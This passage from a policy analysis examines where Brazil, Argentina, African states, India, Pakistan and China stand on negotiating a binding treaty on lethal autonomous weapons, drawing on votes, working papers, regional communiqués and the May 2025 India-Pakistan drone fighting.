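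Damico's chairmanship is therefore no better evidence of Brazil's policy than Gill's was of India's. Brazil wanted a binding instrument both before and after he chaired the talks, which is better evidence. It kept that aim under Michel Temer, Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, three presidents with very different politics.

### The Belén communiqué

While Damico was chairing the talks, Brazil also took part in a regional conference that Costa Rica hosted in February 2023. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports that 29 Latin American and Caribbean states took part, including Brazil and Argentina. More than 30 governments endorsed the resulting Belén communiqué, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). In it, they acknowledged the need "to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument".

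The communiqué contains no timetable and does not commit anyone to a particular forum. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* welcomed it partly for leaving the forum open, because it made political work outside the CCW more normal and brought in Caribbean states that have no seat there.

A month later the leaders of the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain and Portugal, echoed the communiqué at a summit in Santo Domingo. Brazil and 21 other states sent the summit text to the Secretary-General in 2024 as a joint reply to his request for views. The leaders wanted new rules guided by human rights law as well as humanitarian law. India objects in the First Committee to adding human rights law.

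Many of the signatories gave up little, since they have no prospect of building such weapons. Brazil's signature is more significant because the country has the largest arms industry in Latin America.

### What Brazil wants in a protocol

Brazil explained its ideas most fully in two working papers from August 2020. Earlier that year, its foreign ministry and navy had held a seminar on autonomous weapons at the Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro. *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a volume published by FUNAG, the foreign ministry's public foundation, reprints both papers.

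Brazil recommended a simple definition from the ICRC and SIPRI, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks its own targets once activated, including the Harpy. It also proposed an addition about "intelligent" weapons that learn from experience. The Harpy does not learn, so a definition that required both parts would exclude it, much as China's ban does. Brazil probably did not intend this, because it offered the addition to make the definition "more comprehensive". It also warned that the search for a definition could become a "conceptual trap", whereas China wanted definitions settled first.

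The papers are most original on human control, which Brazil separates from human judgement. Judgement belongs to commanders and operators, and depends on their training, doctrine and rules of engagement. Control concerns which mode the weapon is in, from manual to automatic, and whether someone can supervise it, override it and stop an attack. Brazil preferred control as the standard because it considered control objective. Good faith and sound judgement are not enough, because an officer may intend a lawful strike and the weapon may still hit something else. In March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which is close to what Brazil had rejected six years earlier.

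One of Brazil's examples is a rule that a weapon may switch from semi-automatic to fully autonomous mode only after a supervisor enters a password. Investigators would then know who was responsible. The example also shows that Brazil did not want to outlaw every fully autonomous mode. A password entered an hour before an attack gives little control over which target the machine picks, so most of the protection would have to come from the ability to intervene later.

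Brazil would allow more autonomy in defence than in attack. Against incoming missiles, a weapon could carry out some of the critical functions on its own, so warships could keep their automatic guns. In offensive operations, Brazil would require greater human control and limited autonomy, especially in populated areas. A Harpy sent to hunt for radars would fall under these stricter rules, and its crew would at least have to be able to call it off. But the line between defence and attack is not always clear, because an army resisting an invasion might consider it defensive to use the same Harpy against the invader's radars.

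Brazil was much less specific about prohibitions. It suggested banning the production and use of "certain categories of AI weapons" on ethical and moral grounds, without naming the categories. A ban on production would go further than the ban on use alone that China proposed in 2018, but nobody can tell what Brazil would have to give up until it says which weapons it means.

Brazil came closer to naming a category of prohibited weapons in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it complained that the expert group's final report did not recognise the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Brazil said this obligation follows from existing humanitarian law, so Brazil would have given up little if the report had restored the prohibition.

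### Humanitarian law and the "have nots"

Brazil and India both start from humanitarian law. India argues that the norm already exists and that states should spell it out, but Brazil wrote in 2020 that the existing rules are insufficient, because an army can't hand a machine the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants or to weigh civilian harm against military gain. Brazil also worried that learning weapons would become less predictable over time, which would weaken the link between a commander's decision and its result.

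Humanitarian law also suits Brazil because it limits how states fight without stopping them from arming. Brazil wrote that this law does not hamper "strategic competition and technological development". A government that wants to keep a modern army and an arms industry can therefore support a new protocol without contradicting itself.

Brazil added that new rules should not create asymmetries between "haves" and "have nots". The phrase recalls old complaints about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Brazil called that treaty discriminatory and joined only in 1998. A badly written ban on autonomous weapons could create similar inequality in access to civilian technology, a concern India and China share.

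However, Brazil mentioned defence needs in the same sentence, so it seems to want equal treatment in military technology too. This gives it a reason to insist on rules that apply to everyone but little reason to delay them, because the richest states would probably pull further ahead without rules.

### Twenty-five days to write a protocol

Brazil worked with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland to draft the September 2025 statement on readiness to negotiate. The version that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) later submitted on behalf of 42 parties leaves open whether the result should be binding, but Brazil (2025) committed itself to a legally binding instrument in a separate paper. Brazil also co-sponsored that year's General Assembly resolution and asked other delegations in the First Committee to support it.

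In October 2026 Brazil joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing negotiations on a new CCW protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the proposed group would meet for twenty-five days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The expert group had needed thirty days over three years just to agree on elements.

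The seven asked negotiators to build on the elements from September and did not list any bans. This made the proposal easier to support but postponed the hardest question, which was what to ban. Sri Lanka and the State of Palestine, for instance, want to prohibit weapons that target people, but the elements contain no such ban. The deadline was more demanding because it would have forced governments to show within a year what they could accept. The review conference instead chose a weaker two-year mandate, according to the legal news service JURIST.

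### Where Brazil might be hedging

If Brazil is hedging, it is most likely doing so through its loyalty to the CCW. All its formal proposals for a treaty would keep the negotiations there, where Russia or the United States can block them. But Brazil has not used the forum as a reason to resist work elsewhere. It joined the Belén communiqué, and in 2024 it sponsored the resolution that created consultations in New York. In September 2026 it called the CCW the "best path", but added that, given the urgency, the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed". It did not say what it would do if the CCW failed again.

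Brazil has a mixed record on treaties negotiated outside the CCW. It belongs to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 it told the First Committee that it was worried about the erosion of that ban. But it has not joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Brazilian diplomats have objected that the treaty's supporters bypassed the CCW, and that the treaty exempts some advanced munitions that only a few countries can make. Brazilian companies were producing cluster munitions at the time. Brazil might therefore also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons if a group of states wrote one without the major powers.

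Brazil's arms industry also has a stake in autonomous weapons. An industry association sent a speaker to the Rio seminar, where Admiral Alvaro Monteiro said that armed forces were trying to build AI into their weapons "with maximum efficiency". The exception for defence and Brazil's repeated talk of balance would help companies that want to sell such systems. These interests have probably influenced the kind of protocol Brazil wants, but there is less evidence that they have weakened its demand for one. Brazil has kept asking for negotiations and for a shorter deadline than most arms producers would accept.

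States could use voluntary declarations, such as those from the REAIM summits on military AI, to look responsible while avoiding a treaty. In 2020, three years before the first summit, Brazil presented political declarations, corporate codes of conduct and shared military doctrines as steps towards a protocol. It listed them as useful methods "besides legal texts" and suggested that regional defence meetings issue declarations of their own for the same purpose. Whether Brazil signs a particular Western-led declaration therefore matters little unless it offers the declaration in place of a treaty, which would be hedging.

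In 2026 India suggested that governments compare how they apply the agreed principles at home, which Brazil had proposed in a 2020 paper. In the same paper, Brazil also asked for negotiations to begin and wrote that it was "meaningless to wait" for the technology to develop further, while India still wants time to deliberate. China accepts a ban in principle, but on a class of weapons so narrow that it would restrict almost nothing. Brazil accepts a broad definition, asks for binding rules on the weapons it covers, and has proposed a date for the draft.

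### Argentina's change of course

Latin American solidarity can't explain Brazil's position, because Argentina endorsed the same regional texts and then voted against the 2025 paragraph on future negotiations. For several years before that, Argentina had gone further than Brazil. In 2021 it belonged to a group of ten that wanted to prohibit all autonomous weapons aimed at people, and in 2022 it helped submit a complete draft protocol to the expert group.

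Argentina's position was already mixed in its May 2024 reply to the Secretary-General. Argentina recalled the draft protocol and supported meaningful human control, but it also said that no measure should limit the right of states to "acquire, produce, transfer or use autonomous technologies". If those technologies include weapons, hardly any ban could meet that condition. Argentina then listed alternatives to binding instruments, from political declarations to shared military doctrines, in almost the same words that Brazil had used in 2020. Brazil had presented these alternatives as steps towards a protocol, but Argentina did not say what they should lead to.

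Argentina's president, Javier Milei, took office in December 2023 and moved the country much closer to the United States. Both countries voted for the 2024 resolution and opposed the paragraph on negotiations a year later. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the alliance influenced Argentina's vote.

Even so, Argentina has not become an open opponent like Russia. In September 2026 it asked for a mandate to adopt an instrument with "clear rules and specific measures", according to the United Nations transcript, but it did not say whether those rules should be binding.

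## African states: a shared call for a treaty and uneven commitment

African governments have jointly asked for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but most have done little individually to pursue one. Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa have each pressed for negotiations. Many others vote for the General Assembly's resolutions but rarely speak about the subject, and Mali, Niger and Burundi have at times voted against them. Few African governments hedge the way India and China do. Their apparent reluctance is often, though not always, due to a shortage of diplomats.

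### The African Group in Geneva and New York

The African Group is a caucus of governments that agree on joint statements, which one of them reads out. The group has no vote, and its position doesn't bind its members. In New York it includes all 54 African members of the UN, but in the CCW it speaks only for the African states that have joined the convention, about half of the 54. Egypt, Nigeria and Sudan signed the convention in the early 1980s but did not ratify it, and Ethiopia, Kenya and Zimbabwe never signed.

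In 2018, the group called in Geneva for a ban on autonomous weapons outside human control. African delegations there have also asked for binding prohibitions and restrictions rather than a general statement of support for humanitarian law, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria.

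The group had its largest effect in March 2026. By the end of 2025, 46 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, with Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria among the last four to join (Stop Killer Robots, *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, 2025). During the expert group's March session the number rose from over 40 to over 70, and Varella mentions a group of African states among the newcomers. Automated Decision Research counted 26 new supporters that week and included in its count a statement from the African Group in favour of a binding instrument. About two dozen African states belong to the CCW and few had signed up before, so that statement probably accounts for most of the increase.

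Counting a group statement as support from every member is reasonable but generous. Each government had a chance to object to the wording, but not objecting doesn't necessarily mean it has decided to negotiate. Burundi belongs to the CCW, so the group was also speaking for it in March 2026, even though Burundi had voted against the General Assembly's resolution on the same weapons three months earlier.

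At the expert group's last session, in August and September, the African Group called the draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". According to Automated Decision Research, the African Group meant the text as it stood at the start of the week. Other delegations then insisted on deletions, so the expert group adopted a weaker draft than the one the African Group had endorsed.

The group asked for less in New York. In October 2025, the African Group (2025) told the First Committee that international law applies fully to AI and autonomous weapons, and that human control and accountability must remain central. It did not ask for a treaty on these weapons, although in the same speech it asked for a binding instrument to prevent an arms race in outer space.

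The omission probably reflects priorities rather than doubt, because the group had been asking for binding rules in Geneva for years. Eight paragraphs of the speech dealt with nuclear matters, while only one covered AI, autonomous weapons and cyber security. The group expressed grave concern about small arms, which are fuelling wars in Africa. It also aligned itself with a statement by the Non-Aligned Movement. Unlike India and China, it did not raise access to civilian AI, although it defended states' right to peaceful nuclear energy.

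### Freetown and the African Union

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's main human rights treaty, took a position before most governments did. In its 2015 commentary on the right to life, it called for meaningful human control wherever a machine selects human targets or uses force. Its members are independent experts who can't commit any government. They based the requirement on human rights law, which India wants to keep out of the First Committee's texts.

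In April 2024, Sierra Leone hosted a conference in Freetown for ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. In their communiqué, the participants supported negotiations on binding prohibitions and restrictions and called for urgent talks to achieve meaningful human control. No regional conference could have secured a clear negotiating mandate, and allAfrica points out that this communiqué could not. The communiqué is poor evidence of what Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger think, because they had announced in January that they were leaving ECOWAS.

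The African Union's Peace and Security Council has addressed autonomous weapons as part of military AI in general. In March 2025 it asked for a common African position and an African charter on AI. It has also called for governance frameworks that follow humanitarian law and establish meaningful human control. These are requests for a policy, and in November 2026 allAfrica was still urging the African Union to settle its members' differences and agree on a negotiating stance.

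African institutions have kept the phrase "meaningful human control" while the drafters in Geneva moved away from it. Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria accepted the newer language when they joined the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which notes "growing convergence" around context-appropriate human judgement and control. They may have considered this a reasonable concession to start negotiations, where they could still ask for a stricter standard.

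allAfrica bases its case for a treaty on the continent's experience with cluster munitions, which foreign companies made and which have done lasting harm to African civilians. Many African armies would have to import autonomous weapons too. The analysis therefore suggests that governments require suppliers to disclose a weapon's targeting functions and test results, and reassess the weapon after software changes. A government could adopt such a rule at once, without waiting for Geneva. Doing so would be better evidence of commitment than another joint statement, because it might rule out a weapon that the army wanted to buy.

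### Five governments with records of their own

**Sierra Leone** has the most consistent record. It supported a moratorium in 2013, and in 2021 it was one of the ten states that wanted to prohibit all autonomous weapons aimed at people. That December it delivered a joint statement for eleven states in the expert group, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). It has sponsored every General Assembly resolution on the subject. Its foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, spoke in the same session as the UN Secretary-General when the New York consultations opened in May 2025.

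Hosting a conference and sponsoring four resolutions takes a lot of work for a small foreign ministry like Sierra Leone's, even if a sceptic could say that the country gives up nothing because it has no prospect of building these weapons. A government that only wanted to look good could have voted yes without doing either.

**Nigeria** has often spoken for other states. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* shows that in 2021 it read out the African Group's statement and another for a group of thirteen states that included Sierra Leone. In 2026 it went further and co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution with Egypt and Sierra Leone. According to allAfrica, the resolution called on the CCW's parties to negotiate additional rules, so sponsoring it is strong evidence against hedging.

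Nigeria is asking for a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which it has not ratified. It can speak at the talks in Geneva but cannot take part in consensus decisions, and it could not join a new protocol without first joining the CCW. It could make its support for a protocol more credible by ratifying the convention, which it can do without waiting for any other state.

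**Egypt** is in the same legal position. It called for a ban at the first informal CCW meeting in May 2014, long before Brazil proposed a binding instrument. Egypt has a full vote in the General Assembly but not in the CCW, so it has a practical reason to value the work in New York. It spoke there in May 2025 about the expert group's work and about security. Egypt sponsored the 2026 resolution but may not join any resulting treaty, since it has stayed out of the treaties banning chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines.

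**Algeria** had also called for a ban by the end of 2016, and it does belong to the CCW. It spoke in four of the thematic sessions in New York, on law, humanitarian concerns, security and technology, more than any other African state listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). It clearly had no objection to discussing the weapons outside Geneva, but it sponsored none of the four resolutions, so it has participated in the debate more than it has led it.

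South Africa has the firmest view on where the talks should be held. When it asked for a negotiating mandate in September 2026, it called the CCW the "most appropriate and credible framework" and did not want the talks moved elsewhere. According to the United Nations transcript, it also said the next stage should build on existing progress rather than dilute it, and that rising military spending and tension were reasons to negotiate rather than retreat.

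South Africa argued that multilateralism is strong because it brings all states together, including those with different security interests and technology. This argument only partly fits the CCW, which includes the major military powers, because about half of African states are not parties and have no vote. South Africa did not say what should happen if one of those powers kept blocking a protocol.

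Still, it asks the CCW for a result, so its loyalty to the CCW isn't a hedge. It also spoke at the New York consultations, so it apparently objects to moving the negotiations, not to discussing the issue elsewhere. At the end of the 2021 review conference, it was the only African state among the sixteen on whose behalf Switzerland delivered a joint closing statement.

### Why Mali, Niger and Burundi broke ranks

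Mali and Niger voted against the resolution in committee in 2023 and for its successor a year later. Neither government appears to have explained its votes in public, so any account of their reasons has to be inferred from the timing of the votes.

Ties with Russia are the obvious explanation for the first vote, but they can't explain the yes votes in 2024. Mali's military rulers had brought in Russian fighters in late 2021. Niger's army seized power in July 2023, about three months before the committee voted, and was turning away from France. By the 2024 vote, Niger had moved closer to Russia by taking in Russian military instructors, and Russia still opposed the resolution. Burkina Faso's military government had also turned to Russia, but it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2023.

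Changes of government explain even less. The coup may account for Niger's vote in 2023, but the same officers were in power when Niger voted yes. Mali's leadership did not change between the two votes either.

The wording doesn't explain why Mali and Niger changed their votes, since a government with doubts about the 2023 text had more reason to oppose the more demanding 2024 text. Perhaps they followed Russia in 2023 without giving the subject much thought, and later preferred to vote with the rest of Africa. This is a guess, but it fits the votes better than a change of policy on the weapons would.

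Burundi's votes are more erratic. In 2025 it went from abstaining to voting no within a month. The text had not changed, so the wording can't have caused that shift. In October 2026 it abstained again, according to allAfrica, although the new text was more demanding. The same president was in office throughout.

Russian influence is possible here too, but the evidence is thin. In December 2025, Burundi voted the same way as Russia on autonomous weapons and on military AI. The United States did too, so the votes don't show whether Burundi was following Russia, the United States or neither.

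The Republic of Congo joined Burundi in abstaining in October 2026. It had supported the milder resolution in 2024, so it may have objected to the stronger call for negotiations. According to allAfrica, the two abstentions suggest that the African position might be less widely shared than hoped, but two votes on a continent of 54 states are weak evidence for that. The gap between the few governments that work for a treaty and the many that only vote for one seems more important.

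### Telling silence from caution

A government may rarely speak because it has reservations it does not want to announce, or because it has only a few diplomats to cover every UN body in Geneva. Its behaviour on unrelated subjects can help show which reason applies.

Ten African states voted for the 2025 resolution as a whole but did not vote on paragraph 3, which mentions future negotiations. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that three of them, Benin, Equatorial Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, did much the same on 31 October with an Egyptian text about nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. They missed both paragraph votes and then voted for the whole text. Delegations that do this on two unrelated subjects are probably just saving their effort for the final vote.

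Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger also did not vote on paragraph 3, but all three voted on both paragraphs of the Egyptian text. At the same meeting, none of them voted on the first four contested paragraphs of a Japanese text on nuclear disarmament, three of which Russia opposed. The three governments are close allies, so they may have agreed to avoid paragraph votes that would set them against Russia. But Benin and Equatorial Guinea missed the same four votes, so the absences may have an ordinary cause.

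Kenya, another of the ten, voted on two of those four Japanese paragraphs and skipped the two that divided the committee most. That looks more like a choice not to vote than an absence. If Kenya made the same choice on paragraph 3, it was being cautious, though one example from another subject is weak evidence.

In Geneva, the lack of staff affects who speaks. Automated Decision Research recorded contributions from 49 countries at the March 2026 session, and none of the 25 it names as the most active is African. Much of the work also took place between sessions. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch consulted the CCW's parties on the draft on two days in June and three in August, and held a separate meeting for observers. A small mission can hardly follow all of this alongside its other work. Having one diplomat speak for the whole African Group is a sensible way to cope,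 but it hides what individual governments think.

A sponsorship programme pays for some delegates to attend. It brought ten to the final session with money from Australia, China, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Slovenia. In den Bosch told them he hoped they would consider joining the CCW, which suggests that they came from states outside it. According to the United Nations, Germany told the preparatory committee that it had given 50,000 euros that year. Such sums can bring someone to Geneva for a week, but not fund a mission to follow three years of drafting.

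Holding office does not necessarily indicate influence either. Uganda presided over the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The Non-Aligned Movement was then due to nominate the president of the 2026 review conference but could not present a candidate, and Switzerland took the post. A lack of staff may only partly explain these problems, because Stop Killer Robots sees the trouble over the 2025 meeting as part of a deliberate effort to undermine the CCW.

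The New York consultations in May 2025 removed one obstacle by including states outside the CCW. Many governments from the Global South warned there that autonomous weapons could spread quickly, including to armed groups, and make wars easier to start, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*. Seven African states spoke: Algeria, Egypt, Malawi, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Egypt, Nigeria and Zimbabwe have no vote in the CCW, so the change of forum widened the debate. But most African governments did not speak in New York either, so access was not their only difficulty.

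Staffing would matter even more if supporters of a treaty tried the majority route under Article 8 of the CCW. According to Stop Killer Robots, the Secretary-General would write to every party for its view. Governments that had spoken only through the African Group would have to reply individually, and those that didn't reply would not count towards the majority. By September 2026, 70 parties had expressed support for negotiations, but without the African ones the number would fall far below the 65 needed.

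## Do rivalry and arsenals explain the positions?

Sierra Leone has no prospect of building an autonomous weapon, so it would lose nothing under a ban. India borders two nuclear-armed rivals and has companies that make loitering munitions. The contrast suggests that governments take positions to suit their security interests. If so, states that face armed rivals and can build autonomous weapons will resist binding limits, and states with neither a rival nor the ability to build them will support limits.

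This prediction leaves out states that meet only one of the two conditions. Brazil could build such weapons but has no armed rival, while Algeria has a rival in Morocco but imports most of its armed drones.

| State | Armed rival | Can build autonomous weapons | Predicted position | Actual position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Pakistan, China | Yes | Resists limits | Hedges; voted no in 2023 and yes in 2025 |
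| China | United States, India | Yes | Resists limits | Proposes a very narrow ban; abstained from 2023 to 2025 |
| Pakistan | India | To some extent | Resists limits, if it counts as able | Asks for a treaty |
| Brazil | None | Yes | No prediction | Asks for a treaty |
| South Africa | None | Yes | No prediction | Asks for a negotiating mandate |
| Algeria | Morocco | Little | No prediction | Has called for a ban |
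| Sierra Leone | None | No | Supports limits | Sponsors resolutions |

The General Assembly's vote of December 2023 provides a rougher check across more states. Fifteen opposed the resolution or abstained, and Human Rights Watch named five of them as heavy investors in military AI for autonomous weapons: China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye. Russia also fits that description. But Madagascar, Mali, Niger and South Sudan withheld their support too, and none of them has a comparable programme. The United States, which has one of the largest, voted yes. So the ability to build these weapons can't fully explain how states voted.

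### Why a rival might want a ban

Having a rival is not in itself a reason to refuse a treaty, because the treaty could bind the rival too. When two hostile states consider banning a weapon, each has to compare a future in which both have it with one in which neither does. A state that expects to build more or better versions than its rival will tend to prefer that both have the weapon, and a state that expects to fall behind will prefer that neither does.

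Each state also has to consider what would happen if it obeyed the ban and its rival cheated. A software change is easy to hide, and cheating by a more dangerous rival would do more harm.

Rivals that pose a severe threat to each other should both be wary of a ban they can't verify. But if relative advantage drives their positions, they should disagree about a ban, since they can't both win an arms race. India and Pakistan are the best pair for telling these two motives apart, because they are rivals and took opposite sides in 2023.

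### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on 7 May. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), both countries used drones to damage each other for the first time in the four days that followed.

Pakistan appears to have sent the first large wave of drones that night. India said they targeted fifteen places. Pakistani military spokesmen denied the attack at the time. India identified one of the drones as the Turkish-made Songar, and Indian newspapers reported that most of the rest were cheap and basic, perhaps meant to clutter radar screens and test the air defences. The drones did very little damage.

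India responded the next morning, reportedly with Harpys and a newer variant, the Harop, which lets an operator choose the target by video. India said it had disabled an air-defence radar in Lahore. Pakistan acknowledged four injured soldiers and partial damage to equipment. If the reports about the Harpy are right, India used a weapon that selects its own targets against another nuclear power six months before both countries voted for a resolution on such weapons.

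Analysts disagree about how much the loitering munitions achieved. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, attributes the precision of India's strikes to these weapons, intelligence and deception. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* estimates that they neutralised a negligible number of air-defence systems relative to the number of drones India launched. Both could be right, because a drone that misses a radar can still distract its crew or make them reveal their position. But if the weapons achieved as little as the second analysis suggests, India would give up less by accepting limits on them than its purchases imply.

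The fighting also gave both governments a reason to want some limits. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* finds that drones and loitering munitions made it harder for each military to judge how far the other was escalating. India presented its response as equal to what Pakistan had done, but Pakistan had denied doing anything, so its public saw a new act of aggression. The Stimson Center adds that even Pakistanis who knew their country had acted may have thought attacks on Lahore and Karachi disproportionate.

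### What the two countries have bought and built

India was interested in these weapons before the May fighting. In January 2021 its army demonstrated a swarm of 75 drones attacking mock targets. Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended the opening of a test range for loitering munitions in Nagpur on 30 March 2025, according to The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025). India also makes its own loitering munitions, such as the Nagastra-1. *Silent Wings over Vermilion Skies* (Pradhan, 2025) discusses it alongside the Harpy as a weapon of the May fighting.

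Pakistan is only one reason for these programmes. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) traces the region's turn to drones and long-range precision weapons partly to India's border standoff with China, which began in 2020. More than twenty soldiers died in clashes that year.

Pakistan relies more on foreign suppliers. In September 2026 its army signed a memorandum with the American drone maker Powerus that included an initial order, according to Geo News' *Pakistan Army, US drone maker Powerus sign MoU including initial order* (2026). The company would not disclose the order's value. News of a much larger deal came in November, days before the CCW's review conference. Militarnyi's *Turkey to Supply Pakistan With 100,000 MERKÜT FPV Drones and Localize Production* (2026) reports that Pakistan ordered 100,000 small Turkish attack drones, 500 loitering munitions and 250 ground systems. The three-year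 contract provides for assembly and production in Pakistan.

This order does not clearly contradict the treaty that Pakistan has proposed. The 100,000 drones are a type that a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera, so a person picks the target. The contract also includes ten unmanned helicopters that can fly pre-programmed missions on their own, but that does not mean they select targets. The 500 loitering munitions would conflict with the proposed treaty if they can choose targets without human control, but it is unclear whether they can.

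Pakistan evidently does not take its position from its suppliers, since it supported the 2025 resolution and China, Türkiye and the United States did not vote for it.

### Threat or relative advantage?

India voted against the 2023 resolution and Pakistan voted for it, a difference that threat does not explain, because Pakistan appears at least as threatened as India. SIPRI estimates that India spent about 86 billion dollars on its military in 2024 and Pakistan about 10 billion. The Stimson Center finds that Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft on the first day of the May 2025 conflict, but that it has a "meaningful and serious vulnerability" to Indian air attack. India's air defences largely defeated Pakistan's drones.

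Relative advantage explains the difference better, since Pakistan would probably lose a race in autonomous weapons. The events of 2025 make its concern about falling behind look reasonable, though they can't have caused a position it took in 2013.

India's and Pakistan's positions on other weapons also fit this explanation. Neither country has joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which are cheap and simple enough for both to make. *India's Explanation of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) defends the mines by citing the needs of states "with long borders", and Pakistan could make a similar argument. India supports negotiating a ban on new production of material for nuclear weapons, but Pakistan has blocked the negotiations. Pakistan thus opposes a treaty that would lock in an Indian advantage, while supporting one on autonomous weapons that might prevent India from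 gaining an advantage.

India's statement on mines may also help explain its caution about autonomous weapons. India said it could give up mines more easily if other technology did the same defensive job at a reasonable cost. Armed sensors or drones that guard a border with little supervision might be such a technology, and a government that hopes to replace its mines with them would not want a treaty to ban them. India did not make this connection itself.

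Relative advantage does not easily explain India's position, because India also has a stronger rival. China's military budget was more than three times India's in 2024, by the same estimates. If the prospect of losing a race makes Pakistan ask for a treaty, it should make India want one that binds China. India may doubt that China would obey, or it may expect to catch up. It may also consider the two rivals together. Pakistan used Chinese fighter jets, missiles and air defences in its 2025 conflict with India, and Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) reports that China now figures more prominently in New Delhi's calculations about Pakistan. Any of these explanations could be true, but none follows from the idea that the weaker side wants a ban.

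India's later votes are even harder to explain. It abstained in November 2024, fought Pakistan in May 2025 and voted yes that November. India became more willing to support a resolution on autonomous weapons just after using loitering munitions against a rival, which should have made it less willing. Security interests can explain why India avoids committing itself to a treaty, but not why it stopped opposing the resolutions.

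### A vote on the balance in South Asia

The rivalry is much easier to see in a vote unrelated to autonomy. On 2 November 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution by Pakistan and Belarus on regional control of conventional arms by 180 votes to 2, with India and Israel against and no abstentions. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports that India's delegate, Anmol Sher Bedi, called conventional arms control a global issue. He also objected to asking the UN Disarmament Commission for principles on regional agreements, because it had already agreed texts on the subject in 1993, 1999 and 2017.

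Mishra (2026), in *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution*, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that New Delhi does not accept the notion of a conventional balance in South Asia. An agreement that balanced India's forces against Pakistan's would require much larger cuts from India, which would then have to face China with what was left. India therefore has a real military reason for saying that its security concerns extend beyond the region.

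The same people said India had taken this position for nearly three decades, so it predates the fighting of 2025. They also denied any coordination with Israel. Reaching Critical Will records only one vote against the equivalent resolution in 2025, which must have been India's, so Israel's opposition was new.

India objected to the Pakistani text that touched on the balance of forces, but in 2025 it let two others pass without a vote, one on regional disarmament and one on confidence-building measures. The autonomous weapons resolution came from Austria, did not compare India with Pakistan, and applied to China as much as to any other country. That may be why India could eventually vote for it alongside Pakistan.

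The 180–2 vote also weakens the guess that India stopped opposing the autonomous weapons resolutions because it disliked being in a small minority. For decades, India has been willing to vote almost alone when it thinks a text would harm its security. If it had seen the same danger in the autonomous weapons texts, it could have kept voting no.

### China's programmes and exports

China fits the prediction fairly well. It has rivals in the United States and India, and it has invested in autonomous weapons for years. In 2017 a Chinese state company flew 119 small drones together, and in 2020 it launched a swarm of loitering munitions from a truck. Neither demonstration proved that the drones could choose their own targets, but both showed that China was working on most of the technology needed for an autonomous attack.

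China also has a commercial interest in armed drones, which it has sold to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Nigeria and other countries. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Esper had an interest in making a competitor look reckless, and advertisements often exaggerate. Still, a ban covering such drones would hurt Chinese exporters, while the five-part ban China proposes would hardly affect them.

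The timing of China's proposals provides some support for the relative-advantage explanation. China asked for a protocol in 2016, when the United States was well ahead in armed drones, and proposed its narrow definition in 2018, after it had begun flying its own drone swarms. But the explanation becomes too flexible if we can treat China as behind the United States whenever it asks for a ban and as ahead of India whenever it limits one.

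### Brazil and South Africa: able but not threatened

Brazil's last war with a neighbour ended in 1870. Its industry could probably produce autonomous weapons if the government paid for them. In 2022 the aircraft maker Embraer bought a stake in the Brazilian drone company XMobots, which agreed in 2023 with the European missile maker MBDA to arm one of its drones. Brazil kept asking for a treaty, even after Venezuela revived its claim to much of Guyana in late 2023 and Brazil reinforced its northern border.

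Like Brazil, South Africa has no hostile neighbour and wants a mandate to negotiate. It also has an arms industry, and in 2021 the South African company Paramount unveiled a loitering munition designed to attack in swarms. The two cases suggest that an arms industry does not turn a government against limits when the country has no enemy to arm against. However, exporters can lobby against rules even in a peaceful country, so both governments' support might weaken if their companies started selling such weapons in large numbers.

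### African armies that buy armed drones

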